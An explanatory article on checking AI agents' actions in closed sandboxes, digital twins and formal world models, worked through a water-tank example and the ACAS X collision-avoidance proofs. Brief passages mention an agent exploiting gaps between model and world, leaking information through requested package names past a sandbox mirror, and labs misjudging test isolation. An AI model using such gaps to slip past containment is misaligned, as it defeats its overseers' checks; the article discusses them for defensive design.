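# Closed sandboxes and digital twins for checking what AI agents' actions will do

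## Sandboxes, digital twins and models of an agent's consequences

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running code, sending messages, placing orders or opening a valve. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so it would help to know their effects beforehand. One proposal is to confine the agent to a world simple enough to model completely, check every consequence of its actions there, and release into the real world only what passes.

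The proposal uses two older engineering tools that do different jobs. A sandbox, which comes from computer security, is an environment that lets a program act while blocking or controlling its effects on anything outside. A digital twin, which comes from aerospace engineering, is a simulation of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system.

### A tank with a pump

A water tank holds a whole number of units from 0 to 10. Both extremes are unsafe, because at 0 the users have no water and at 10 the tank overflows. In each step, a pump adds 2 units only if the level is 4 or lower, and the users draw 0, 1 or 2 units. If they draw more than is left, the level becomes 0. The tank starts with between 3 and 6 units.

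The *agent* is the program that controls the pump. A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, which for the tank is a single number, the level. The agent has two *actions*, adding 2 units or adding none. A *transition* is one step from a state to a state that may follow it. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed, and here the rule is to pump when the level is 4 or lower. A *run* is a sequence of states, such as 6, 4, 4, 5, 3, that begins at an allowed starting state and moves only by transitions. A state is *reachable* if some run contains it.

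The next state depends on the users as well as on the current state and the action, so at level 4 with the pump on, the next level may be 4, 5 or 6. The example lists these levels without giving their probabilities.

Computer scientists describe this as a transition system. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) defines one as a quadruple $(S, A, \rightarrow, s_0)$ of states, actions, transitions and an initial state. The tank has eleven states, two actions and four possible starting states instead of one. The extra starting states are harmless, and *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) allows for them by replacing the single initial state with a condition that any starting state must meet.

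A *safety property* states that something bad never happens. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) contrasts it with a *liveness property*, which states that something good does happen. A finite run can refute a safety property. For example, a run that reaches 0 or 10 refutes "the level is never 0 or 10", whatever happens afterwards. No finite run can refute the liveness property "the level eventually returns to 5", because the level might still return later. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten steps", turns it into a safety property.

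The tank's safety property takes about a minute to check. From level 3, the pump adds 2 and the users draw up to 2, so the next level is 3, 4 or 5. From 4, it is 4, 5 or 6. At 5 and 6 the pump is off, so the next level is 3, 4 or 5 from 5, and 4, 5 or 6 from 6. None of these twelve transitions leaves the range from 3 to 6, so no run of any length reaches 0 or 10.

The range from 3 to 6 is called an inductive invariant. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) defines this as a set of states that contains every initial state and that no transition leaves. If the set also contains no bad state, the system is safe. The set may include states the system never reaches. For example, the range from 1 to 9 also meets all these conditions, although the tank never visits 1, 2, 7, 8 or 9. This is useful in bigger systems, where nobody can compute the reachable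 states exactly but somebody may find a simpler set that contains them.

### Isolation and prediction

The definitions in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, all concern isolation and permissions: which files, network connections and other resources an untrusted program may touch. None mentions prediction. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the same idea to AI agents. The model itself stays outside the sandbox, and AISI's testing framework, Inspect, executes each command the model issues inside it. AISI's protocol classifies isolation along three axes: the tools the model may use, the barriers against breaking out into the host computer, and the systems the model can reach over the network.

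A pump controller can't flood anything if it runs in a container (a sealed-off group of processes on a shared computer) with no network connection. But running it there doesn't show whether its actions would have made the tank overflow.

A simulator, by contrast, is a program that stands in for the real system and computes what would follow from an action. Given level 4, the pump on and a draw of 1, it returns 5. It isolates only what runs in it. A command to a simulated pump moves no water, but an agent that can also run code on the host machine could open a network connection, and the simulator would not stop it. Getting both prediction and isolation requires putting the simulator inside a sandbox.

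Some systems look like simulators but are not. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, distinguishes renderers, which generate images or video of a world, from simulators, which model its underlying state, and planners, which choose actions. Developers optimise renderers for plausibility. A video generator could produce a convincing picture of a filling tank without keeping count of the units in it, and that picture would be useless for checking the pump.

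A digital twin is a simulator linked to one real system. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) traces the term to NASA around 2010. Its definition requires that data from the physical counterpart update the twin, that the twin can predict, and that information flows both ways. If the pump on a tank wears out and starts adding 1 unit instead of 2, a plain simulator of the tank keeps adding 2. A twin receives readings from the tank's level sensor, which no longer fit the old rule, so the twin's operators or software can correct the rule.

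Definitions of a digital twin differ on whether data must flow automatically from the twin back to the real system. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) sets out a popular classification by automated data flows. A digital model has no automated flow in either direction, a digital shadow has one only from the real system, and a digital twin has flows both ways. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses "twin" more loosely for a one-way shadow, on the grounds that cybersecurity makes it highly unlikely that the twin would ever control the system. The looser sense, a simulator that follows one real system through its data, is enough for checking an agent's actions. A cautious operator would want to interrupt any automatic path from the twin to the real system so that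 actions can be checked before they take effect.

However, updating a digital twin can make earlier checks out of date, because each check covers only one fixed version of the model. The National Academies expect that engineers will have to revisit some or all of the earlier verification when the physical system or its sensors change.

The proposal most needs a *consequence model*, which gives the states that may follow from a given state and action. An ordinary simulator run produces one outcome. At level 4 with the pump on, a simulator that picks the users' draw at random might return 5, and a thousand runs might miss the one sequence of draws that empties a badly designed tank. The consequence model returns 4, 5 and 6 together, and a checker can follow all three. Much of the AI literature calls this a "world model", but the term's meaning varies. Zhang and colleagues mean an AI system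 that has learned from data how an environment responds to action. In work on formal guarantees, a world model can also be a few lines that an engineer wrote by hand.

### The proposal and the guaranteed-safe framework

With these terms the proposal has three steps.

1. Restrict the agent to a world whose states, actions and outside influences somebody has modelled.
2. Check all consequences there against a safety property, as with the twelve transitions of the tank.
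3. Release what passes, which may be a single plan, a program or a whole policy.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind this approach. It argues that testers who attack a model can find failures, but that finding none doesn't limit how many remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper instead proposes a quantitative guarantee built from three components: a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes how far the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model has to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible effects rather than too few.

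In their formal version, a policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over actions. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and state, because the modeller may not know which odds apply. For the tank, the set can contain one distribution for each possible draw, each making a single outcome certain. A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the tank, that number is 1 if no run reaches 0 or 10, and 0 otherwise. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

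The real tank appears nowhere in $\psi(\pi, m)$. The guarantee relates a policy to a model, and whether the model fits the world is a separate matter. The National Academies draw a similar line between verification, which asks whether a program correctly solves the model's equations, and validation, which asks how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. (The word "safety" also shifts a little. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important requirements on an AI system in general, not only for properties that a finite run can refute.)

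Without a world model, a verifier can only check how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it could check that the controller never switches the pump on when its reading is above 4. To check an outcome, such as whether the tank ever overflows, it also needs some account of how water behaves. World models vary widely in quality, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would give if it worked. The tank versions in the table are illustrations.

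| Level | World model | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on old pump logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans made | A system that proposes many candidate tank models and should rate the waterworks' own model as plausible |
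| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for level and demand that engineers have gone through line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A rule with a proof that it allows everything the water and pipes can do |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The claim about the controller's reading and the pump switch |

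Level 0 has no world model because nobody has stated the assumptions, and Level 5 has none because the claim doesn't need any assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models, such as those engineers make for aircraft controllers, to reach Level 4 or 5. That seems too high, because the tank's hand-written rule is clear but is closer to Level 3 until somebody proves that it covers the physics of a real tank. For Level 1, Zhang and colleagues find that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a learned world model in safety-critical use.

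People are the hardest thing to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be something like a general AI, and probably nobody could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The tank example models users this way, without explaining why they draw 2 units. This works if the list is long enough to include what they might do.

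An obvious objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic to model in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a doubtful model yields a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. Second, the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third reply is the strongest. The first covers only the uncertainties that somebody thought to include, and the second shows at most that an accurate model could exist somewhere inside a capable system, which doesn't help if people cannot audit it.

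The framework also differs from older plans to keep a powerful AI in a box, which mostly limit the channels through which the AI can affect the world. In the guaranteed-safe design, a verifier checks the AI's outputs and lets through those that pass. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes an approach between these two, with a proof about the software layer between an AI and the outside world. The AI is modeled as a black box that may return any action, so the proof needs no assumption about the AI's intentions.

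The tank example shows what working only at the boundary can and cannot guarantee. If a guard blocks every command to pump above level 4, the tank cannot overflow, whichever agent is in control. But it can still run dry, because an agent that never pumps sends no command for the guard to block. To prevent that, someone has to guarantee something about what the agent does or let the guard run the pump itself. Either way, they have to know how fast the water level falls.

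Twelve transitions were enough to decide this for the tank. Whether a similar approach can work for an agent that writes software or runs a real waterworks depends on the answers to three questions.

What can proofs or tests establish inside the modelled world, and how large can that world become before the checking stops working?

A proof about a model may not hold in the real world, even if the proof contains no mistake. For example, if a burst pipe that the model leaves out draws 3 units a step, the tank falls from 5 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. An agent might also find such differences between the model and the world and exploit them.

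The pump's guarantee still holds outside the sandbox as long as nobody draws more than 2 units, the pump adds 2 and the sensor reads correctly. When any plan, program or policy leaves the sandbox, people have to write down such conditions and notice when one of them fails.

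## What makes a world closed

The safety check on the tank worked because the example came with a complete list of what could happen. A *closed world* is an environment where nothing can happen that isn't on its list. An environment must meet four conditions to be closed.

| Condition | What it requires | How a real tank could break it |
|---|---|---|
| All states listed | Every situation the environment can get into corresponds to a state on the list | The pump's motor burns out, and the list has no state for a dead pump |
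| All actions listed | The agent can do nothing to the environment except the listed actions | The controller can also run the pump backwards and take 2 units out |
| No unlisted outside influence | Apart from the agent's action, only listed influences affect the next state | Rain comes in through an open hatch |
| No unlisted channel out | What happens inside affects the outside only by listed routes | The pump lowers a well that a farm also uses |

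The first three conditions amount to having a correct rule for the next state. If $s$ is the level, $a$ is what the pump adds (0 or 2) and $e$ is what the users draw (0, 1 or 2), the tank's rule is

$$s' = \min(10, \max(0, s + a - e)).$$

Without the cap at 10, the world would not be closed, because pumping at level 9 could lead to 11, which is not on the list of states.

The fourth condition is separate from the others. If the pump drains the farm's well, the tank's level still stays between 3 and 6 and the proof about the tank is still correct, but the farm has no water.

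A closed world can be unpredictable, since nobody knows what the users will draw from the tank next. It can also be unsafe, since a controller that pumps regardless of the tank's level will flood it.

### Reiter's databases and Savage's small worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) introduced the closed-world assumption, which formalizes in logic the idea of treating a list as complete. It counts a basic fact as false whenever the fact doesn't follow from the database. In the paper's example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight doesn't connect them. The opposite, the open-world assumption, counts such a fact as unknown.

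This saves a lot of writing, because false statements about a domain usually far outnumber true ones. But as Reiter points out, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". The tank model lists three possible draws and doesn't mention rain, a leak or a second pump, so a checker rules them out.

The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose an engineer records that valve 1 or valve 2 is open, without knowing which. Neither "valve 1 is open" nor "valve 2 is open" follows from the record, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including "the tank never overflows". Reiter shows that the assumption can't contradict a consistent database that contains only Horn clauses, which are roughly plain facts, prohibitions and if-then rules with a single conclusion. A consequence model can handle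 the valves more simply by listing one state for each possibility and following both.

Unlike a database, a consequence model has to describe what changes as well as how things are. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* discusses the closed-world assumption alongside a "frame default" for causal worlds, which assumes that anything an action isn't known to change stays the same. The tank's rule also depends on this default, because it assumes that switching the pump on doesn't change the users' habits. According to the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the rules for a statement must cover all the cases in which it is true. If the only rule for an overflow involves the pump, rain can never cause one in the model.

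The statistician Leonard Savage adds an account, from decision theory, of how much detail the list needs. Savage (1972), in a book first published in 1954, defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can use a small world with two states, rotten and good. Each stands for $2^{11}$, or 2,048, states of the whole dozen. The small world ignores the condition of the other eleven eggs, but every state of the dozen still falls under one of its two descriptions.

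Savage distinguishes grouping states together from leaving states out altogether, which he allows when a person regards them as virtually impossible. The difference matters for a safety check. "Level 4" covers both a tank of warm water and a tank of cold water, which is harmless as long as both respond to the pump in the same way. Leaving out the frozen tank is riskier, because if the real tank freezes, the model has no state for it.

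Savage also found that a small world can be consistent on the inside and still be wrong. His theory infers people's probabilities from the bets they prefer. Suppose a woman thinks a dry year and a wet year equally likely, and somebody offers her bets with a convertible car as the prize. The car is worth 3 to her in a dry year and 1 in a wet one. A bet on a dry year is then worth 1.5 to her and a bet on a wet year 0.5. An analyst whose small world treats the car as a prize of fixed value will infer that she gives dry weather a probability of 75%, when she really gives it 50%. In general, the inferred probability $Q$ of an event $B$ is

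$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E[h-g \mid B]}{E[h-g]},$$

where $P$ is her real probability and $h-g$ is how much more the prize is worth to her than no prize.

The inferred probabilities are fully consistent with each other, so the mistake can't be detected from inside the small world. Savage calls such a world a pseudo-microcosm. He thought the danger of being misled by one was remote, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and considered that a reason for caution. He was more confident about lotteries, because the numbers drawn ordinarily affect a person's life only through the lottery's rules. This is another form of the third condition, that the small world has no unlisted link to the rest of the world.

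### Closed by construction, by isolation or by stipulation

Chess is closed because its rules define its environment. A move that breaks them isn't a chess move. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition". A program is also closed if its language has fixed semantics, meaning exact rules for what every instruction does. But only the abstract game or program is closed, since a player can still knock over the board and a computer's memory can fail.

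A container with its network connection cut is closed by isolation. The software inside usually has far more states than anyone has listed, so isolation only helps with the last two conditions, which concern what comes in and what gets out. Whether isolation works depends on the operating system, the network settings and the people who configured them. In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that they had wrongly believed certain test environments were isolated.

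A waterworks model that leaves out the weather is closed by stipulation. Its equations are as closed as chess. The stipulation is that the real waterworks behaves like the equations, and a storm can make this false.

Only closure by construction is a fact about the environment itself. The other two are claims, and people have to look for mistakes in them in different places. Engineers can inspect a container and try to break out of it, but inspecting a model does little to reveal what its author left out, because the missing thing is in the world. Binmore notes that in science we can't even guess which sets of states people will later consider reasonable.

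### A container with a package mirror

Agents that write software need libraries, so an operator may leave an otherwise sealed container with one open route to a mirror, a server with copies of public software packages. If the mirror holds a fixed set of packages, it can count as a listed influence, because somebody can write down exactly what the container may receive.

Some mirrors, however, fetch a missing package from the public internet on request. Anyone who publishes a package can then get code into the container. An agent can also send information out through the name of the package it requests, such as "level-4-pump-on", even if no such package exists. Two containers that are both described as having "no network except the mirror" can therefore differ on both the third and the fourth condition.

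### Tools played by a language model

ToolEmu, a test framework from 2023, replaced an agent's tools with a language model that made up the tools' responses. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a more controlled version for company services. For each request, a mock service makes one call to a language model, which receives the service's identity, the test's background story and guidelines containing the correct data. The service gives out information only if the request properly identifies the relevant customer, order or piece of equipment, and otherwise refuses politely.

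This kind of environment does well on the fourth condition, because no real service receives a command, but badly on the first. A language model that generates the replies may output that there are 12 units in a tank that holds 10, or that the pump is away for repair. The guidelines make this less likely, but a language model also enforces them, so nobody can list every possible reply. Testers can find bad behaviour in such an environment, but they can't check it exhaustively because they don't have a complete set of outcomes.

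### A simulated company

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) builds a closed world by generating a fictional company, with its staff, customers, support tickets and chat messages. Agents reach it through simulators of products such as Salesforce and Slack. The same settings and random seed always produce the same company, and a program computes the right answer to every test question from the final records.

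The drawback is that the simulators refuse every request that would change data, so the agent's actions have almost no consequences in the fictional company. The benchmark can show that an agent misreads a sales record, but not what would happen if the agent deleted it.

Nobody can check the company against an original either, because none exists. Gruenbaum and colleagues, who work for the vendor Eon, score its realism against Eon's operational data and published sources. The average score rose from 61.8 to 97.0 across 23 companies, but the same score guided the revisions, so it is weaker evidence than a fresh test would be. *Era by Eon* (2026), from the same vendor, calls the combined simulators a "digital twin" of the company. This is a loose use of the term, since there is no real company to send the twin data.

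In *MiniCorp* (2026), agents run a simulated online shop that faces a separately modelled market, and the market's response to their decisions affects what they do next. The market is therefore a listed outside influence, and its resemblance to a real market is assumed.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, don't simulate a running company. They generate test scenarios from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. Against a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, these scenarios covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built from invented user personas. The advantage over simply prompting a language model with the agent's role and industry, which reached about 41%, was not statistically significant after correction. (They deliberately withheld 30% of the ontology's regulatory constraints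 from the generator, which may have lowered their own figure. Tuan also founded the company behind the platform.)

Their main limitation is again Reiter's assumption. If a regulation is missing from the ontology, no scenario is designed to test it, which Tuan and Sanyal call "a systematic blind spot". They also report a case that looks like Savage's ignored distinctions. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, a screening agent missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, which they attribute to a rule that stripped the diacritics from Vietnamese names.

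### Digital twins

A digital twin is hard to call a closed world because its purpose is to exchange data with something outside it. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) introduced the division into digital models, shadows and twins when they sorted the manufacturing literature by how far each system was integrated with its real counterpart. They found little work on full twins and more on models and shadows.

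The direction of the data flow determines which conditions of closure matter. A digital model can simply be defined as closed. A shadow receives readings that can change its state at any moment, so they must be listed as outside influences. If a full twin's output controls the real pump, an agent that experiments in the twin is also experimenting on the waterworks. This control over the real system distinguishes a full twin from a shadow, and it makes the twin unsuitable as a sandbox.

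A practical answer is to copy the twin's current state and settings, cut the links in both directions, and let the agent act in the copy. The copy is a plain digital model again, and it starts going out of date immediately.

**Recalibration.** Sensor readings can correct either a twin's state or its parameters, the fixed numbers in its rules. Suppose the level is 4, the twin's rules say the pump adds 2 units per step, and a flow meter shows that users draw 1. The twin predicts a level of 5, but the sensor reads 4. To correct the state, the software replaces 5 with 4. To correct the parameter, it estimates what the pump added as the new level minus the old level plus the draw, which gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. It can average this estimate over many steps to limit the effect of one faulty reading, and lower the pump's rate from 2 to 1 if the average stays near 1.

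Without the flow meter, the same reading would also fit a healthy pump with a draw of 2, or a healthy pump with a draw of 1 and a leak of 1. Changing any of these numbers makes the twin fit the sensor again, but each change leads to different predictions, because a worn pump matters only when it is running and a leak matters all the time.

**Untried interventions.** A twin can fit years of records and still be wrong about an action nobody has tried. Suppose the users draw 0, 1 or 2 units equally often and the controller pumps at level 4 or lower, as before. In the long run, the next level averages about 4.67 after steps with the pump on and 4.33 after steps with it off. A model that predicts the next level only from whether the pump is on would match those averages and imply that pumping raises the level by a third of a unit. Pumping actually adds 2 units, but most of that effect is missing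 from the averages because the controller only pumps when the tank is low.

Giving the model the current level as well doesn't show whether the pump works. In the records, the pump is always on at levels 3 and 4 and always off at 5 and 6. The records would look the same if the pump were broken and a forgotten float valve let in 2 units whenever the level was 4 or lower. But if somebody pumped at level 6, a working pump could raise the level to 8, while a broken one couldn't raise it at all.

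More records under the same rule would never separate the two explanations, but a single trial probably would. If the operators pump once at level 5, a working pump leads to 5, 6 or 7 and a dead one to 3, 4 or 5, so they can tell which explanation is right from any reading except 5. The trial is also safe under both explanations, which isn't true of every intervention they might want to test.

Drawing on Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, Zou (2026) makes the same point about learned world models in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision. But to justify confidence in a vehicle, engineers often need to know how its safety changes when visibility gets worse, which is a causal question. Binmore's comparison with geometry also applies. Ancient Greeks who measured triangles near home would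 have found that the angles add up to very nearly 180 degrees, but the angles of a triangle drawn across the Earth's surface can add up to much more.

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) calls for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification throughout a twin's design, creation and deployment. It asks for continual verification and validation instead of a single approval at the start, and for methods that work in "extrapolatory conditions", which for the tank would include pumping at level 6. It lists all of these as needing research, and leaves open how far such checks can run automatically while a twin is operating. Anyone who plans to use a twin to clear an agent's actions is therefore relying on methods that were still incomplete in 2024.

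Stating the uncertainty can change the outcome of a check. If the readings don't show whether the pump adds 1 unit or 2, the consequence model should allow both. If the pump adds 1 and users draw 2, the tank goes from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0, so the controller that passed when the pump added exactly 2 units now fails.

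## What it takes to model every consequence

Checking the tank by hand took twelve small sums. For bigger systems, engineers use a program called a model checker. The simplest kind, an explicit-state model checker, visits states one at a time. It needs the start states, a rule that returns every state that may follow a given one (the successor function), and a test for bad states.

### Searching every state

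The checker keeps a visited set, which holds every state it has reached, and a queue of states whose successors it hasn't computed yet.

1. Put the start states in the visited set and the queue. If one of them is bad, stop and report it.
2. Take the first state from the queue and compute all its successors.
3. For each successor that isn't in the visited set, note which state led to it. If it is bad, stop and report it. Otherwise add it to the visited set and the end of the queue.
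4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

For the tank, the visited set starts as levels 3, 4, 5 and 6. The checker computes three successors for each level, and all twelve are already in the set. The queue is empty after four rounds, which proves the tank safe for runs of any length, because no run can leave these four levels.

Suppose an engineer worried about shortages makes the controller pump at level 8 or lower. From 6 the checker finds 8, and from 8 it finds 10, an overflow. It traces its notes back from 10 to 6, a start state, and reports the run 6, 8, 10, in which nobody draws any water. Engineers call such a run a counterexample. No bad run is shorter, because the checker takes states from the queue in the order it found them. Even someone who doubts the model can use a counterexample to check whether the real tank could do the same thing.

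Liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens, need a different search. The checker looks for a loop that a run could repeat forever without the good thing happening. If the users of the original tank draw 2 units at every step, the level can stay at 4 forever, so "the level eventually returns to 5" is false.

### How the number of states grows

Each new variable multiplies the number of states, a growth that computer scientists call the state explosion. A system with 20 yes/no variables has $2^{20}$ states, about a million, which a laptop can search quickly. With 100 variables it has $2^{100}$, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a checker that visited a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all. A hundred yes/no variables is very few for software, since a one-kilobyte file contains about 8,000.

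The checker only has to visit the reachable states. Ten copies of the tank have $11^{10}$ states, about 26 billion, but only $4^{10}$ of them, about a million, are reachable. However, the users can draw water in $3^{10}$ combinations at each step, so there are still about 62 billion transitions to check. If the tanks don't affect each other, an engineer can check each one separately, for a total of 120 transitions. Separate checks may not be valid if the tanks share a supply pipe.

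### Ways to search less

Symbolic search describes sets of states with a formula. The checker stores "the level is between 3 and 6" instead of listing four levels, then works out how that formula changes in one step. Ten separate tanks need ten such formulas instead of a million states. This saves work only if the reachable states have a short description. The formula for an irregular set can grow as long as the list of states, and it is hard to predict which systems will cause this.

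Bounded search checks only runs up to a chosen length. The checker encodes the question "can a run of at most $k$ steps reach a bad state?" as one large logical formula and gives it to a solver. This is a good way to find bugs, but it misses any that take more than $k$ steps to appear. With a bound of one step, the controller that pumps at level 8 passes, because its shortest bad run takes two. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a form of deployment that suits this limit, in which an AI system is approved for a fixed period and then shut down or switched to a safe mode unless it has passed again.

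Another remedy is to merge states. Call levels 1 to 4 "low" and 5 to 9 "high". The original controller always pumps when the level is low, so the next level is between 1 and 6. It never pumps when the level is high, so the next level is between 3 and 9. Neither group leads to 0 or 10, and two merged states are enough to prove the tank safe. But if an engineer puts levels 0 to 3 in one group, the start level 3 falls into the same group as an empty tank, and the checker reports a danger that doesn't exist. Somebody then has to investigate the false alarm and split the group. (A merged model can do everything the original can and possibly more, and only some properties carry over from such a model, safety properties among them.)

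The last remedy is to assume that people, and other parts of the world that are hard to model, can do anything within a stated set of behaviors, as the tank's users can. But the checker then treats the users as if they were trying to break the system, and if the set is too wide, no controller passes.

Some systems have infinitely many states, so no visited set could hold them all. Suppose the tank can hold any amount, not just whole units, and users can draw any amount up to 2. The range from 3 to 6 is no longer an invariant, because at level 4.1 the pump is off and a draw of 2 leaves 2.1. But the level still stays above 2 and never exceeds 6. At 4 or below, the pump makes up for the largest possible draw and can't push the level past 6. Above 4, a draw of 2 still leaves more than 2. These two cases cover all the infinitely many levels in the new range, including some levels between 2 and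 3 that the whole-number model left out.

### A proof about two aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn pilots when another aircraft comes too close. The system can issue 16 instructions about vertical speed, such as "do not climb". To choose one, it uses a table that its designers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts at least half a trillion cases in this table and calls direct verification infeasible.

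In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table of instructions indirectly. For each instruction, they worked out a safe region, the positions and speeds from which following the instruction always prevents a collision. They then compared these regions with the instructions in the table. They counted it as a collision if the intruder came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

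Their model is a hybrid system, which means that it combines separate decisions with continuous motion. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot responds at once with the smallest acceleration the model allows, $a_r$, the height gained after $t$ seconds is

$$h_t = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}a_r t^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches the climb speed } v, \\ vt - \dfrac{v^2}{2a_r} & \text{after that.} \end{cases}$$

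The intruder is in the safe region if, at every moment, it is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this path. Climbing faster only widens the vertical gap. Suppose $a_r$ is a quarter of $g$ (the acceleration due to gravity) and the intruder is flying level at the same altitude, closing at 1,000 feet per second. The instruction is then safe if the intruder is more than about 6,050 feet away when the pilot receives it.

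Real pilots take time to react, so the fuller model gives them up to five seconds, in which they may accelerate up or down by as much as half of $g$. In the worst case, the pilot dives for five seconds after an instruction to climb, which raises the required distance in the same encounter to about 45,000 feet. The guarantee covers anything the pilot does within these limits, including some very odd flying, so the instruction can't be proved safe in many encounters where an ordinary pilot would be fine.

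*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, gives the theorem in this form (with the safe region written here simply as $L$):

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\mathit{advisory};\, ?L \,\cup\, \mathit{skip});\, \mathit{acc};\, \mathit{motion})^{*}]\; \mathit{nocol}$$

The square brackets contain a loop. In each round, ACAS X either issues a new instruction that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old one. Then the pilot chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star means the loop may repeat any number of times. If the encounter starts in the safe region, there is never a collision. $L$ serves the same purpose as the range from 3 to 6 in the tank.

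The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn, its sensors are perfect, and its pilot obeys within the time allowed. The model also has no air traffic controller, although Jeannin and colleagues mention a 2002 collision over Überlingen in which the older warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting orders.

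They first checked 4,461,600 head-on encounters and found 44,306 (about 1%, though the paper prints 1.2%) in which the table's instruction failed the safety test. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any instruction to help, but in the other 32,782 a different instruction would have been safe. In one example, two aircraft would have passed safely, but ACAS X told a climbing pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeyed by levelling off, the aircraft would collide.

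In a follow-up, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), the team checked all 648,591,384,375 points of a newer table. This was feasible because the safe regions already account for every future path, so each point needed only arithmetic. With a three-second delay for the pilot, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, had an unsafe instruction where a safe one existed. A separate comparison, assuming the pilot reacts at once, gave a similar share. One of its cases revealed an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the designers began correcting.

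Not all of these points are faults in ACAS X, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the first instruction forever, while ACAS X may strengthen or reverse it a moment later. Passing the check at the points of the table also doesn't fully cover what ACAS X does between them, where it interpolates and can produce an instruction that isn't the best one at any of the surrounding points. The check still found real problems in a system close to deployment, although the designers had already found some of them through simulation.

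Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* covers follow-up instructions, and the 2021 paper treats the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own decisions. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which offers a way to derive the formulas for the safe region automatically. Researchers have used the same proof software on train control, cars, motorway traffic and robots, according to *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020). In all of these, a few equations describe most of what matters for safety, but there are no such equations for a company's email or a hospital ward.

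### World models that language models write

Language models can now do some of the modelling work. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, had them write world models as ordinary programs. A person describes the states, the actions and the rules in plain language, and states some invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The language model then writes a program that computes the next state. (An agent that has to work out a game's rules by playing has a harder job.)

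The software accepts a program if it has the right form and keeps the invariants on a set of test cases. A second language model can also compare the program with the rules. This is much weaker than the exhaustive check of the tank. Suppose the tank's invariant is that the level stays between 0 and 10. A program that ignores the users and only adds water, up to the limit of 10, passes every possible test case, even though it wrongly describes a tank that never runs dry.

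Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that "verified" means the program respects the invariants and passes the tests, which doesn't prove that it matches the real rules. When they used a small model with 3 billion parameters, every program it wrote passed their checks, but none got all the rules exactly right.

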